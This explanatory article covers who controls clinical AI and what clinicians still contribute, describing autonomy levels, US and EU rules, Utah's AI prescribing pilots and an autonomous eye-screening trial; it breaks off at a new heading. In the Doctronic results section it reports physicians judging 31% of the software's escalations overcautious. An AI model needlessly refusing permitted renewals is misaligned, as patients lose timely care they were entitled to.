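# Who manages clinical AI, and what human clinicians are still needed for

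## Clinical AI and the kinds of control over it

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to perform or advise on tasks in patient care. Hospitals, clinics and patients use it to read scans, watch for signs of deterioration, answer medical questions and handle prescriptions. People debate who should control this software and answer for what it does, and what human clinicians (licensed professionals who treat patients) still have to contribute once software can do part of the work.

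A patient can encounter several of these systems within a few months. Suppose a woman of 61 with high blood pressure goes for a routine mammogram. Software scores the images for signs of cancer, and a radiologist reads them alongside the score. Some weeks later a kidney infection puts her in hospital, where a second program analyzes her pulse, temperature and blood results and alerts her nurse to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At home, she asks a chatbot why she feels dizzy and follows its advice, and no clinician sees the exchange. Then her blood-pressure tablets run out. An online service asks her some questions and renews the prescription, usually with a physician's approval, though Utah is piloting renewals without that approval.

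The mammogram score and the sepsis alert are decision support, meaning clinical AI that advises a clinician, who then decides. The chatbot is autonomous clinical AI, meaning its output takes effect without a clinician first approving that case. The renewal service is also autonomous if no physician signs. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) describes current practice as almost entirely decision support, in which the clinician either forms a view before seeing the software's output or sees the output from the start. The paper argues for handing some cases over to the software.

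### A scale of autonomy

Two categories are too few for this range of uses. A program that looks up a guideline and one that fills in a prescription for signature both count as decision support, but they leave the physician with very different amounts of work. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose five levels instead. The woman's repeat prescription can illustrate each level.

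- A0, informational support. The software shows the physician her recent readings, her current dose and the relevant guideline.
- A1, advisory decision support. The software recommends renewing at the same dose, or warns that the tablets interact with another drug she takes. The physician writes the prescription.
- A2, human-confirmed execution. The software fills in the whole prescription, down to the pharmacy, and nothing goes out until the physician approves it.
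- A3, bounded delegated action. The software renews the prescription itself, for drugs on a fixed list and patients with stable readings, and passes everyone else to a clinician.
- A4, adaptive autonomous management. The software looks after her blood pressure over months, raising and lowering doses as readings arrive from her home monitor.

Hashem Zikry, an emergency physician who also works for the AI health company Counsel Health, reported in the Los Angeles Times in 2026 that the US government was soliciting proposals for a form of A4, in which AI would manage heart failure independently.

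A level on this scale applies to a particular task and action in a particular workflow, not to a product. The same renewal software is at A2 in a clinic that requires a signature and at A3 in one that has switched the signature off. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* makes the same distinction between what a system can do and what people let it do, so a highly capable system has little delegated authority if a clinician must approve each action beforehand. When a manufacturer cites test scores as a reason for more autonomy, the scores are evidence of capability, and someone still has to decide how much authority to give the system.

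Liu and Liu single out two of the four steps up the scale. They call the step from A1 to A2 the action-enablement boundary because the software begins to prepare something that a computer can carry out. At A1, nothing happens unless the physician writes the order, which makes her think about it at least briefly. At A2, the software has already worked out and typed the order, and her approval may be one click in a queue of forty. Liu and Liu therefore require the approval to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. Trials of clinicians reviewing AI advice provide direct evidence on whether clinicians can keep meeting that requirement.

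The step from A2 to A3 is the delegation boundary, beyond which the software acts without anyone authorising each case at the time. All the protection must then come from limits set in advance and monitoring afterwards. A badly drawn rule at A3 also goes wrong for every patient who fits it until somebody notices, whereas a physician who misjudges one renewal harms one patient. The move from A3 to A4 widens what the software may do, but people have already decided to hand cases over at A3.

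The scale's levels depend on who may execute an action and whether a person has authorised it. A chatbot that only talks to a patient fits awkwardly, because it executes nothing and the person who acts on its advice is not a clinician. It is also not known whether two hospitals would give the same system the same level. Liu and Liu themselves call for independent tests of that agreement and of the effect on care. They also treat higher autonomy as optional, and think it may be right for some tasks to stay at A1 or A2.

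For tasks that do move up, they propose two documents. An "automation scope of practice" records what the software may do and under what conditions, much like a nurse's scope of practice. An "autonomy safety case" links that permission to evidence from where the software runs and lists the remaining risks. If the supporting conditions fail, the hospital withholds the action, moves the software down a level or suspends it.

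### Five powers

Managing a system at any of these levels involves authorising it, setting its limits, checking individual cases, being able to stop it, and paying when it does harm. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, similarly separates setting goals, approving high-risk actions, overriding the system and remaining accountable, because a single label for autonomy hides these differences. Any of five parties could hold each power, and in most real arrangements more than one does.

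| Power | Clinician | Hospital | Manufacturer | State | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorising the system | Chooses to use it | Buys and installs it | Puts it on sale | Clears or licenses it | Consents to its use |
| Setting its limits | Narrows its use for particular patients | Sets thresholds and decides who gets alerts | Defines the intended use | Attaches conditions | Refuses some uses |
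| Checking individual cases | Reviews the output before acting | Audits a sample of records | Analyses logs | Investigates complaints | Notices that the advice does not fit |
| Stopping it | Overrides one output | Switches it off on site | Changes or withdraws it everywhere | Orders it off the market | Stops using it |
| Paying for harm | Malpractice claim | Claim against the employer or operator | Product liability claim | Public compensation | Bears whatever nobody else pays |

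The hospital's sepsis alert shows how widely these kinds of control can be divided. The manufacturer developed the model on other hospitals' patients. A committee at this hospital chose the threshold, and the IT department decided to send alerts to the nurse's phone. After nineteen false alarms in one shift, the nurse dismissed the twentieth alert, which was real. She could have checked the case, but she had no say in the threshold and could not switch the alert off. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), two of whom also co-wrote the five-level scale, argue in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* that conventional liability rules are hard to apply to this kind of case because the harm arises from the interaction between model design, local set-up, workflow and use.

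People often use "oversight", "accountability" and "legal liability" interchangeably, but they mean different things. Oversight is watching what a system does, with the power to correct, restrict or stop it. Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and accept its consequences. Legal liability is one form of accountability, the duty to pay for harm. The nurse had limited oversight. The hospital's medical director may have to explain the death to the family without having seen the alert, and an insurer may have to pay without having seen the alert or explained the death.

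The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US physicians, issued a non-binding framework dated 13 October 2026 on agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out clinical functions itself. According to Kallur's summary in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the AMA holds that accountability should depend on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. By that test the nurse has rather little accountability, and whoever chose the threshold has a good deal more. The principle is attractive but hard to apply in advance, because each party can point to something that only another party controlled.

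### The licensed professional as the default

The law starts from the assumption that a licensed professional makes the decisions. In the United States, the states license people to practise medicine and forbid others to diagnose and prescribe, while the federal government regulates products. Autonomous clinical AI is a product that does what the states reserve for licensed people, so it falls between the two systems. According to Zikry, a New York bill treats clinical AI like a doctor practising without a licence, while Utah, Arizona and Texas are building frameworks to speed up its use.

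Physicians' organisations have mostly defended the default. According to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, AMA policy is that AI tools for diagnosis, prescribing or care management must integrate with a physician-led team. The AMA's August framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), presents the profession's core responsibilities as something physicians have preserved through every earlier change of tools. A resolution put to the AMA the same year, *Resolution 1 (A-26)*, sought model legislation against independent licences for AI "providers". The October framework is in slight tension with these positions. Its central principle is that clinical authority should be earned through evidence, and that authority and oversight can change as the evidence does, which, taken at face value, would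 allow software to earn some authority.

### The US exemption for decision support

Federal device law relies on the same default. The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016, removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, interprets that exemption. The agency issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but it shows manufacturers where the agency intends to focus its oversight. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes two resulting categories: "non-device" decision support, which is exempt from device regulation, and "device" decision support, which is not. Software must meet four conditions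 to qualify as non-device.

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern such as an ECG trace.
2. It works with medical information of the kind clinicians exchange about a patient, or with sources such as practice guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
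4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on it.

Most of the 61-year-old's software fails the conditions for exemption. The mammogram score fails the first because it analyses an image. The sepsis alarm fails the third or fourth because it gives a specific output for a decision that cannot wait. The FDA considers urgency because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have led to rejecting it. The agency holds that this bias is worse when there is no time to consider anything else. Software that advises patients is also a device, because the third condition covers only professionals. However, a warning to her physician about a drug interaction can be exempt.

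The FDA draws some fine distinctions. It treats a single blood glucose result from a laboratory as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern. It also ordinarily expects software to offer options instead of one directive, though it does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. This policy covers software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack or stroke from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not the same software predicting an event within the next 24 hours.

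The fourth condition matters most. To satisfy it, the FDA recommends disclosing the intended users and patients, the inputs, a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, and anything missing from the patient's data. In one FDA example of software that fails this condition, a program reads a patient's record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options. The task is not urgent, and the developer trained the program on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The program is still a device because the clinician cannot tell which inputs it considered, whether the developer kept training and validation data separate, or which variables drove the recommendation.

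Even so, a manufacturer qualifies for the exemption by making review possible, and the guidance does not require clinicians to carry it out. For a machine-learning model, "the basis" may also be largely a description of data and validation results, from which a physician can judge how the model was developed and tested more easily than how it produced its output for a particular patient.

Zikry goes further and concludes that the most autonomous clinical AI is the least regulated. On paper this is wrong, because the FDA states that software making recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device. He concedes that such software presumably remains under full FDA oversight, but complains that the government has yet to weigh in on it. His complaint is therefore about enforcement, and his own employer would have to follow the rules he wants.

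### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European legislators require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, whereas Congress made the possibility of human review a reason to exempt software. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The people overseeing the system must be able to monitor it, interpret its output and override it, and must be aware of the danger of relying on it too much. The manufacturer is responsible for building in some of the safeguards, and the deployer, which in medicine will often be a hospital, is responsible for others.

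Article 14 does not require a clinician to approve every case. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The requirement that two people verify a result applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. An A3 system with good monitoring and a reliable way to interrupt it could plausibly comply.

Manufacturers also have time to comply. According to the current text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14* applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. The Act as adopted in 2024 placed medical devices under Annex I, with a start in August 2027, so their start has been postponed by a year. Neither Article 14 nor the FDA's guidance settles the fifth power, deciding who pays when a patient is harmed. That still depends on other law, chiefly malpractice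 and product liability.

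## Utah's pilots in AI prescribing

Utah, like other states, normally requires a licensed clinician to authorise a prescription. Since January 2026 it has been testing an exception through a regulatory sandbox, in which a government suspends certain rules for a named company, for a limited time and under conditions. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, runs the sandbox. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can suspend a rule only if the head of the agency that enforces the rule also signs. In medicine, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing.

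The first company to prescribe under the scheme was Doctronic, which runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with physicians for $39. Its contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is labelled a draft, all three parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. It has a twelve-month term.

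### What the state agreed not to enforce

Utah did not license the software. The division promised to leave certain laws unenforced as long as Doctronic kept to the contract:

- The software may send a renewal of a resident's existing prescription to a Utah pharmacist, and the division will not pursue Doctronic for practising without a licence.
- The software does not have to meet every duty of a telehealth provider. For example, it need not keep a medical record and make it available to the patient.
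- The division will not discipline a clinician whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber, provided that he or she relies on the software and has no direct contact with the patient.

The contract suspends enforcement of the licensing standards for a physician who does nothing except lend her name to renewals. A patient could still sue her for malpractice, but the body that can take away her licence has promised not to act. The office nevertheless tells the public that these standards are untouched, and that a licensed physician's name is on every renewal so that "there is an accountable practitioner behind every order".

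Under the contract, the software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a dose. It may renew only the 192 drugs on an attached list, which includes vitamin E, melatonin, antidepressants, contraceptives, diabetes tablets and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The list excludes controlled substances, such as opioids. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets.

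### How the software handles a renewal

Amlodipine, a common blood-pressure drug, is on the list, so the 61-year-old woman from the previous section could use the service if she lived in Utah. She would open an account, prove her identity and photograph her pill bottle. The software would check the name on the label against hers, then search for her in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If Surescripts showed a newer prescription at a different dose, the software would pass her case to a physician.

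Otherwise it would ask her why she takes the drug, whether it works, what side effects she has noticed, what else she takes, what she is allergic to, and whether she has been ill or had the recommended blood tests. If her answers fitted the guidelines, it would approve the renewal. If she mentioned her dizziness, it should escalate the case to a physician, because dizziness can mean that the dose is too high and the software is not allowed to lower it. She could ask for a human at any point. Her pharmacist would see that an AI had produced the order and could send it back to a Doctronic physician.

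Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported a price of $4 per renewal. Adam Oskowitz, a physician and co-founder of Doctronic, claimed the system is "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The company's own evidence at the time was a comparison on 500 urgent-care cases, in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2%. Urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, so the comparison provides little evidence of how well the system decides whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

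### Three phases of physician review

Doctronic proposed, and the state accepted, a schedule in which physicians do less as the pilot goes on.

| Phase | Cases | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients; now the first 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after the software has issued it |
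| Three | Everyone after that | A monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

On Liu and Liu's scale, Phase One is A2, human-confirmed execution. Phase Two crosses the delegation boundary into A3, because the woman could start taking the tablets before any physician has looked at her case.

The latest published accounts, from the summer of 2026, put the pilot in Phase One, with a physician still approving every renewal before the pharmacy received it. The Associated Press covered the pilot in July in a story that ABC News ran as *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). According to a Russian summary of that story, The Insider's *In the US state of Utah, AI will write prescriptions without human supervision*, Doctronic's physicians were still checking all the decisions, and the company hoped to do without them soon. The contract's twelve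 months ran out in October 2026, and the office says that any continuation requires a decision.

Many reports gave the impression that the AI was already working without physicians. Becker's wrote in January that AI was renewing prescriptions "without physician involvement", but explained further down that physicians were reviewing the first 250 in each drug class. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes a system that renews prescriptions autonomously. These descriptions match what the contract allows in its later phases.

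Doctronic's contract lists things to measure, including the share of requests that the software approves and how often physicians agree with it, but sets no pass mark for any of them, so the office decides whether Doctronic advances. The office wrote a stricter agreement for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to a Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy summary, physicians must agree with Legion's software in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second.

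Even a first phase of 250 renewals without a serious error could not rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, a serious error rate of about one in 83. If a system makes a serious error in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in 250 is (1 − *p*)^250, which is still about 5% when *p* is 1.2%. The change to 250 prescriptions per drug group helps, because a hundred safe renewals of an allergy tablet are not evidence that the system can safely renew a blood thinner.

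### The first results

About three months after the launch, the office posted an update on its page about the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had graded the risk to the patient when the software and a physician disagreed, and it rated no reported case worse than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because most measurements of benefit were due in later phases.

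Figures for the first five months followed in May. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%. Human Progress, quoting a review of the results, reports that physicians thought 69% of the escalations appropriate and the remaining 31% overcautious. Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages give these numbers:

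| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Software escalated the case | 193 | 87 | 280 |
| Total | 848 | 152 | 1,000 |

In 87 of the 152 disagreements, the physician would have renewed the prescription and the software would not have. Those patients had a telehealth appointment they did not need, and perhaps a delay. In the other 65, the software would have renewed the prescription and the physician objected. These are the cases that could hurt someone, but an objection does not mean that the renewal would have caused harm. Each objection counts as one disagreement, however serious the risk. One physician might want a recent blood test before approving the woman's amlodipine, though another month on the same tablets without the test would most likely do her no harm. Another might see that a patient on apixaban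 has started taking ibuprofen, which also raises the risk of bleeding.

Physicians also disagree with each other. Human Progress reports that at least one of two physicians agreed with 97% of the recommended renewals, so both rejected only 3%. If the 91% is an average over both physicians' reviews, they must have disagreed with each other on about 12%. Out of 720 renewals, both physicians would have rejected about 22 and only one would have rejected about 86, so the decision on most of the disputed renewals would depend on which physician reviewed them.

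The agreement between the software and the physicians is also limited as evidence, because the physicians worked for Doctronic and judged information that its software had collected. If the woman forgot to mention that a hospital had stopped one of her drugs, the software and the physician could both approve that drug and count as agreeing. Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small and that the office has begun an independent review.

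The 65 contested renewals matter more as the phases advance. In Phase One, a physician stops them. In Phase Two, all 65 would go to the pharmacy, and a physician would find them afterwards. In Phase Three, if the rate stayed the same, a random sample of 5–10% would catch three to seven of them. Whether Doctronic should advance therefore depends on how bad the worst of the 65 are, which the percentages don't measure. Doctronic's risk grades are more useful evidence, but an outside party needs to check them.

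### Who reports, who pays and who can end it

Doctronic must send the office a monthly report with the number of renewals approved and refused, the rates of agreement with physicians, complaints, and a random selection of redacted cases. It must also report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". That qualification weakens the duty, because a patient who faints on a renewed drug and goes to a local hospital may never tell Doctronic, and the hospital may not know where the prescription came from.

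The contract preserves all of a harmed patient's legal remedies against Doctronic and requires the company to cover any claims against the office and the division. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, the office objected to a clause in Doctronic's terms of service stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and to a cap on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would be $200 for any patient who bought fifty or fewer in six months. The office proposed to delete the malpractice clause and to lift the cap for renewals under the pilot. It now states that companies in the sandbox may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry malpractice insurance covering AI or insure themselves.

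Either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. The termination clause does not give that power to the division, which licenses physicians, or to the medical board that advises it.

### The medical board's demand

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, whose members include physicians and physician assistants, learned of the pilot only after it had gone live. On 20 April 2026, eleven of its fourteen members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. (The Insider's summary places the letter in March, but the letter and the state's reply both give the April date.) The board argued that refills seem routine, but each one needs a clinician to reconsider the dose, check for side effects and new interactions, and ask whether the drug still works (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Without that review, it warned, patients may stay on poor treatment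 for months or years. The board also accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override its duty to protect the public.

The state refused the next day. The directors of the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the state's AI office answered in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that the state had no stake in any company's finances. They reminded the members that the board's role is advisory and that, under the law, such letters should come out of public meetings. They offered to share data and to consult the board about future pilots.

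Their main argument holds only for Phase One. The board objected to software renewing prescriptions without a clinician, which the contract provides for later. Suspending the pilot in April would have protected few patients. The more important decision was whether to move to Phase Two, and the reply gave the board no say in it.

The board's argument also has a weak point, because it compares the software with a physician who reconsiders the treatment at each refill, as physicians should, and many refills do not work that way. In its May memorandum, the office described covering clinicians who approve requests from a queue without looking closely at recent tests. Utah already allows a pharmacist to dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's permission. A fair test would have reviewers compare Doctronic's renewals with a sample of ordinary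 ones without knowing which were which. The contract does not require this.

The board got some of what it wanted. The same memorandum addressed concerns that members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised about particular drugs. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, the office proposed questions about bleeding before each refill, a first supply of only 30 days, a physician visit at about day 90 and current laboratory results on file. These proposals seem inconsistent with the memorandum's assurance that the list excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring. The board has since formed an AI working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on new proposals. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to the board in support, urging it to press for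 strong safeguards and physician oversight.

### The access argument

Supporters of the pilot base their case on what happens to people who cannot get a prescription renewed. Doctronic notes in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas. The office cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in the state have no primary care provider and says new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. It also cites estimates that not taking medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100–300 billion in avoidable spending.

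Those national figures cover every reason for missing a dose. People stop taking tablets because of side effects, cost or forgetfulness, and faster renewals help with none of these except perhaps cost. The share that Doctronic could prevent is unknown. The pilot was supposed to help measure it, but the office said it had not yet done so.

The argument has another problem, which the office acknowledged in its memorandum. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not her kidney function, her blood pressure at the last visit or a specialist's decision to stop a drug. Doctronic's service is for long-term illness, where this missing information matters most. Patients without a regular doctor have the most to gain from the service, but they also have the thinnest records and nobody else to notice a mistake.

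The office considered three responses: requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or hold a free video visit first, encouraging either step without requiring it, or changing nothing. It recommended encouragement, with a reason recorded from patients who declined, because a strict requirement would turn away many of the people the pilot is meant to reach. Encouragement is reasonable for a vitamin or an allergy tablet. For apixaban, the office separately proposed requiring laboratory results, which is closer to a strict requirement. Treating drugs differently according to risk seems better than applying one rule to the whole list.

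### Nolla Health and the first AI-issued new prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah went further and let software start a treatment. Nolla Health, a New York company, began offering acne prescriptions to adults in the state on 5 October. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes the process. Patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history. The software scores the acne from clear to severe and uses the score and history to choose one of eight creams or gels. It then writes the prescription and sends it to a pharmacy under a clinician's name.

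Nolla's software has to judge what is wrong with the patient, whereas Doctronic's relies on a diagnosis that a clinician has already made. Utah compensated by keeping the pilot narrow. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* lists exclusions including severe acne, oral drugs, isotretinoin, and patients who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems. Luis Wenus, Nolla's chief executive, argues that the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, which is probably right for the creams. Mistaking another condition for acne would be more serious, and the review of early cases needs to look for that error.

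The review again has three stages. In the first, a physician approves each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions before the software sends them. HealthDay reports that the second stage covers the next 400 patients, with a physician reviewing their prescriptions weekly after the software has issued them. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead reports 500 patients, which may include the first 100, and daily review. HealthDay says that in the last stage a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month, while ASCO AI in Oncology describes a weekly sample. Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, a deadline that Doctronic's contract lacks.

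The medical board had a larger role this time. Nolla met with it before receiving approval, and HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. That physician has less reason to want the pilot to succeed than Zaid Fadul, a physician on the team overseeing the pilot who is also Nolla's chief medical adviser. Fadul told the broadcaster KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that he would like to see the programme expand and perhaps take patients from the age of 13. The claim that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of Nolla's recommendations also comes from the company.

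The app costs about $5 a month and custom-mixed medicines cost about $50 a month, while a typical dermatologist visit costs $150–300. Nolla also hopes to free dermatologists to see patients at risk of skin cancer. Utah has approved two more pilots, in which August AI would renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions and Expect Fitness would plan pelvic floor therapy for women.

### Whether to license an AI

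Some legislators want to replace temporary exceptions with a licence. According to The Insider, lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states are preparing bills to formally license medical AI services. Many of the bills draw on a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a non-profit established by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. The AMA opposes this, and its policy of November 2026 is that an AI cannot be licensed as a physician. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told the Los Angeles Times that AI that practises medicine should have to meet standards as high as those for humans, and that he did not think it could.

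Supporters of licensing sometimes reply that physicians are protecting their income, and the medical board has accused the other side of financial motives too. Physicians do earn money from visits that a $4 renewal would replace, and Doctronic earns money from the renewals, but these interests don't help decide whether to renew apixaban without a blood test.

The breadth of a medical licence gives the AMA a better argument. A dermatologist's licence also permits her to prescribe heart drugs, and the state relies on her training and judgement to keep her within her competence. Results from eight acne creams could not justify giving software such broad permission. Licensing also works partly by threat, since a physician who loses her licence loses her livelihood, while a company that loses permission for one product can still sell others.

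Supporters could answer that a licence need not be broad. States already license dental hygienists and optometrists for a limited range of work, and a software licence could be limited to specified drugs and patients. It would differ from Utah's agreements mainly by lasting longer and being open to any company that qualified. With either approach, the harder questions are what evidence to require before granting permission, who checks that evidence, and who can withdraw permission.

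Both camps could in principle accept granting authority in steps as a compromise. Utah already does this, and the AMA's October framework accepts the approach. The method depends on setting the pass marks before the results come in. Legion Health's agreement sets them in advance but Doctronic's does not, so the state could move Doctronic to Phase Two on figures that would fail Legion. Doctronic's 91% is well below the 98% required of Legion, though the two percentages may not measure quite the same thing.

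### The federal question

A state can suspend only its own laws, so Utah's pilots must still comply with federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised federal questions about Nolla with ASCO AI in Oncology. She asked whether the software is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before the pilot started and whether it got it. She also asked whether federal law allows an AI tool to prescribe, or only a licensed human. Each order names a physician, perhaps partly to address that last question, but it is not obvious that a name is enough when the physician has never seen the case.

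The FDA has not resolved the matter. Its January guidance treats patient-facing software as a device, but Becker's, citing Politico, reports that the agency declined to comment on Doctronic because the issue fell outside its purview. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, thought the agency might defer to the states, as it has with medical marijuana, or step in later. By July, according to The Insider, the agency said it had authorised no AI chatbot but meant to take a restrained approach. The federal call for AI to manage heart failure suggests that parts of the government want such software.

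Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, has said the state will handle its own responsibilities and leave the rest to the FDA. Under the contract, Doctronic bears the risk and must obtain any federal permits it needs. If the FDA decided the software required clearance, Utah's agreement would not protect the company.

State medical boards face a similar gap, because each has authority only within its own state. Their national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards, has a working group on the subject. Without waiting for the group, Doctronic's founders were in talks with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri by January 2026. They were also considering a national route to avoid negotiating the rules state by state.

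## Autonomous eye screening and the manufacturer's liability

Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice until Utah's AI office objected. IDx, the maker of an older autonomous system called IDx-DR, instead accepted liability in its contracts. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, for damage from diabetes. In April 2018 the FDA authorised it for use without a specialist reading the images, making it the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. IDx is now called Digital Diagnostics and sells the system as LumineticsCore.

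The damage is called diabetic retinopathy, and more than 24,000 people in the United States lose some of their sight to it each year, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). Treatment works best early, yet fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should. IDx-DR lets a clinic test them during a visit they are already making.

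### A screening visit

Suppose a 54-year-old bus driver with type 2 diabetes sees his family doctor for a routine check. If the clinic follows the trial's protocol, the eye test goes like this.

1. A medical assistant takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision.
2. An image-quality algorithm checks the focus, colour, exposure and field of view. If it rejects the photographs, the assistant takes them again.
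3. After three failed attempts, the assistant gives him drops to widen his pupils, waits up to half an hour and tries up to three more times.
4. Once four photographs pass, a diagnostic algorithm looks for tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Within seconds it combines these findings into one result.
5. If the result is "more than mild" retinopathy, the clinic refers him to an eye specialist. If not, he repeats the test in a year. If the photographs never pass, he has no result and needs an examination elsewhere.

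LumineticsCore also sends the result straight to his health record, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*. Nobody at the clinic interprets the photographs, and his family doctor might not feel able to.

### The pivotal trial

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care practices between January and July 2017. Existing staff who had never photographed an eye operated the cameras after four hours of training. Professional photographers then photographed more than twice as much of each patient's retina and took a cross-sectional scan called optical coherence tomography (OCT). Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's results. Both the software and the readers reached a result for 819 patients.

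| | Readers found more than mild disease | Readers found mild or no disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected disease | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Software did not detect disease | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

The software's estimated sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it detects, was 87.2%. Its estimated specificity, the share of other patients it correctly clears, was 90.7%. Both estimates come from a statistical model, so they differ slightly from the raw counts. The specificity estimate also accounts for a change partway through the trial, which began recruiting people with poorly controlled diabetes to find enough cases. Both estimates exceeded their targets, which were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. However, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below its target.

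In this sample, 27% of the positive results and 4% of the negative ones were wrong. The share of positives that are wrong rises where the disease is rarer, to about half in a clinic where 10% of patients have it. A false positive sends the patient to a specialist, who can see that there is nothing to treat. A false negative is more dangerous, but the software missed mostly milder disease. It detected all 16 patients with the most advanced form, in which fragile new blood vessels grow on the retina. It did less well on swelling at the centre of the retina, detecting 16 of the 19 cases that showed on OCT.

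IDx, which Abràmoff founded, paid for the trial. To guard against interference, an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the company away from it until the data were final. The trial's main limitation is that it compared two readings of the same eyes and did not follow patients to see whether the test saved anyone's sight. A specialist's examination is also an imperfect alternative. In earlier studies that the paper cites, ophthalmologists' sensitivity was 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading standard.

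### Use since 2018

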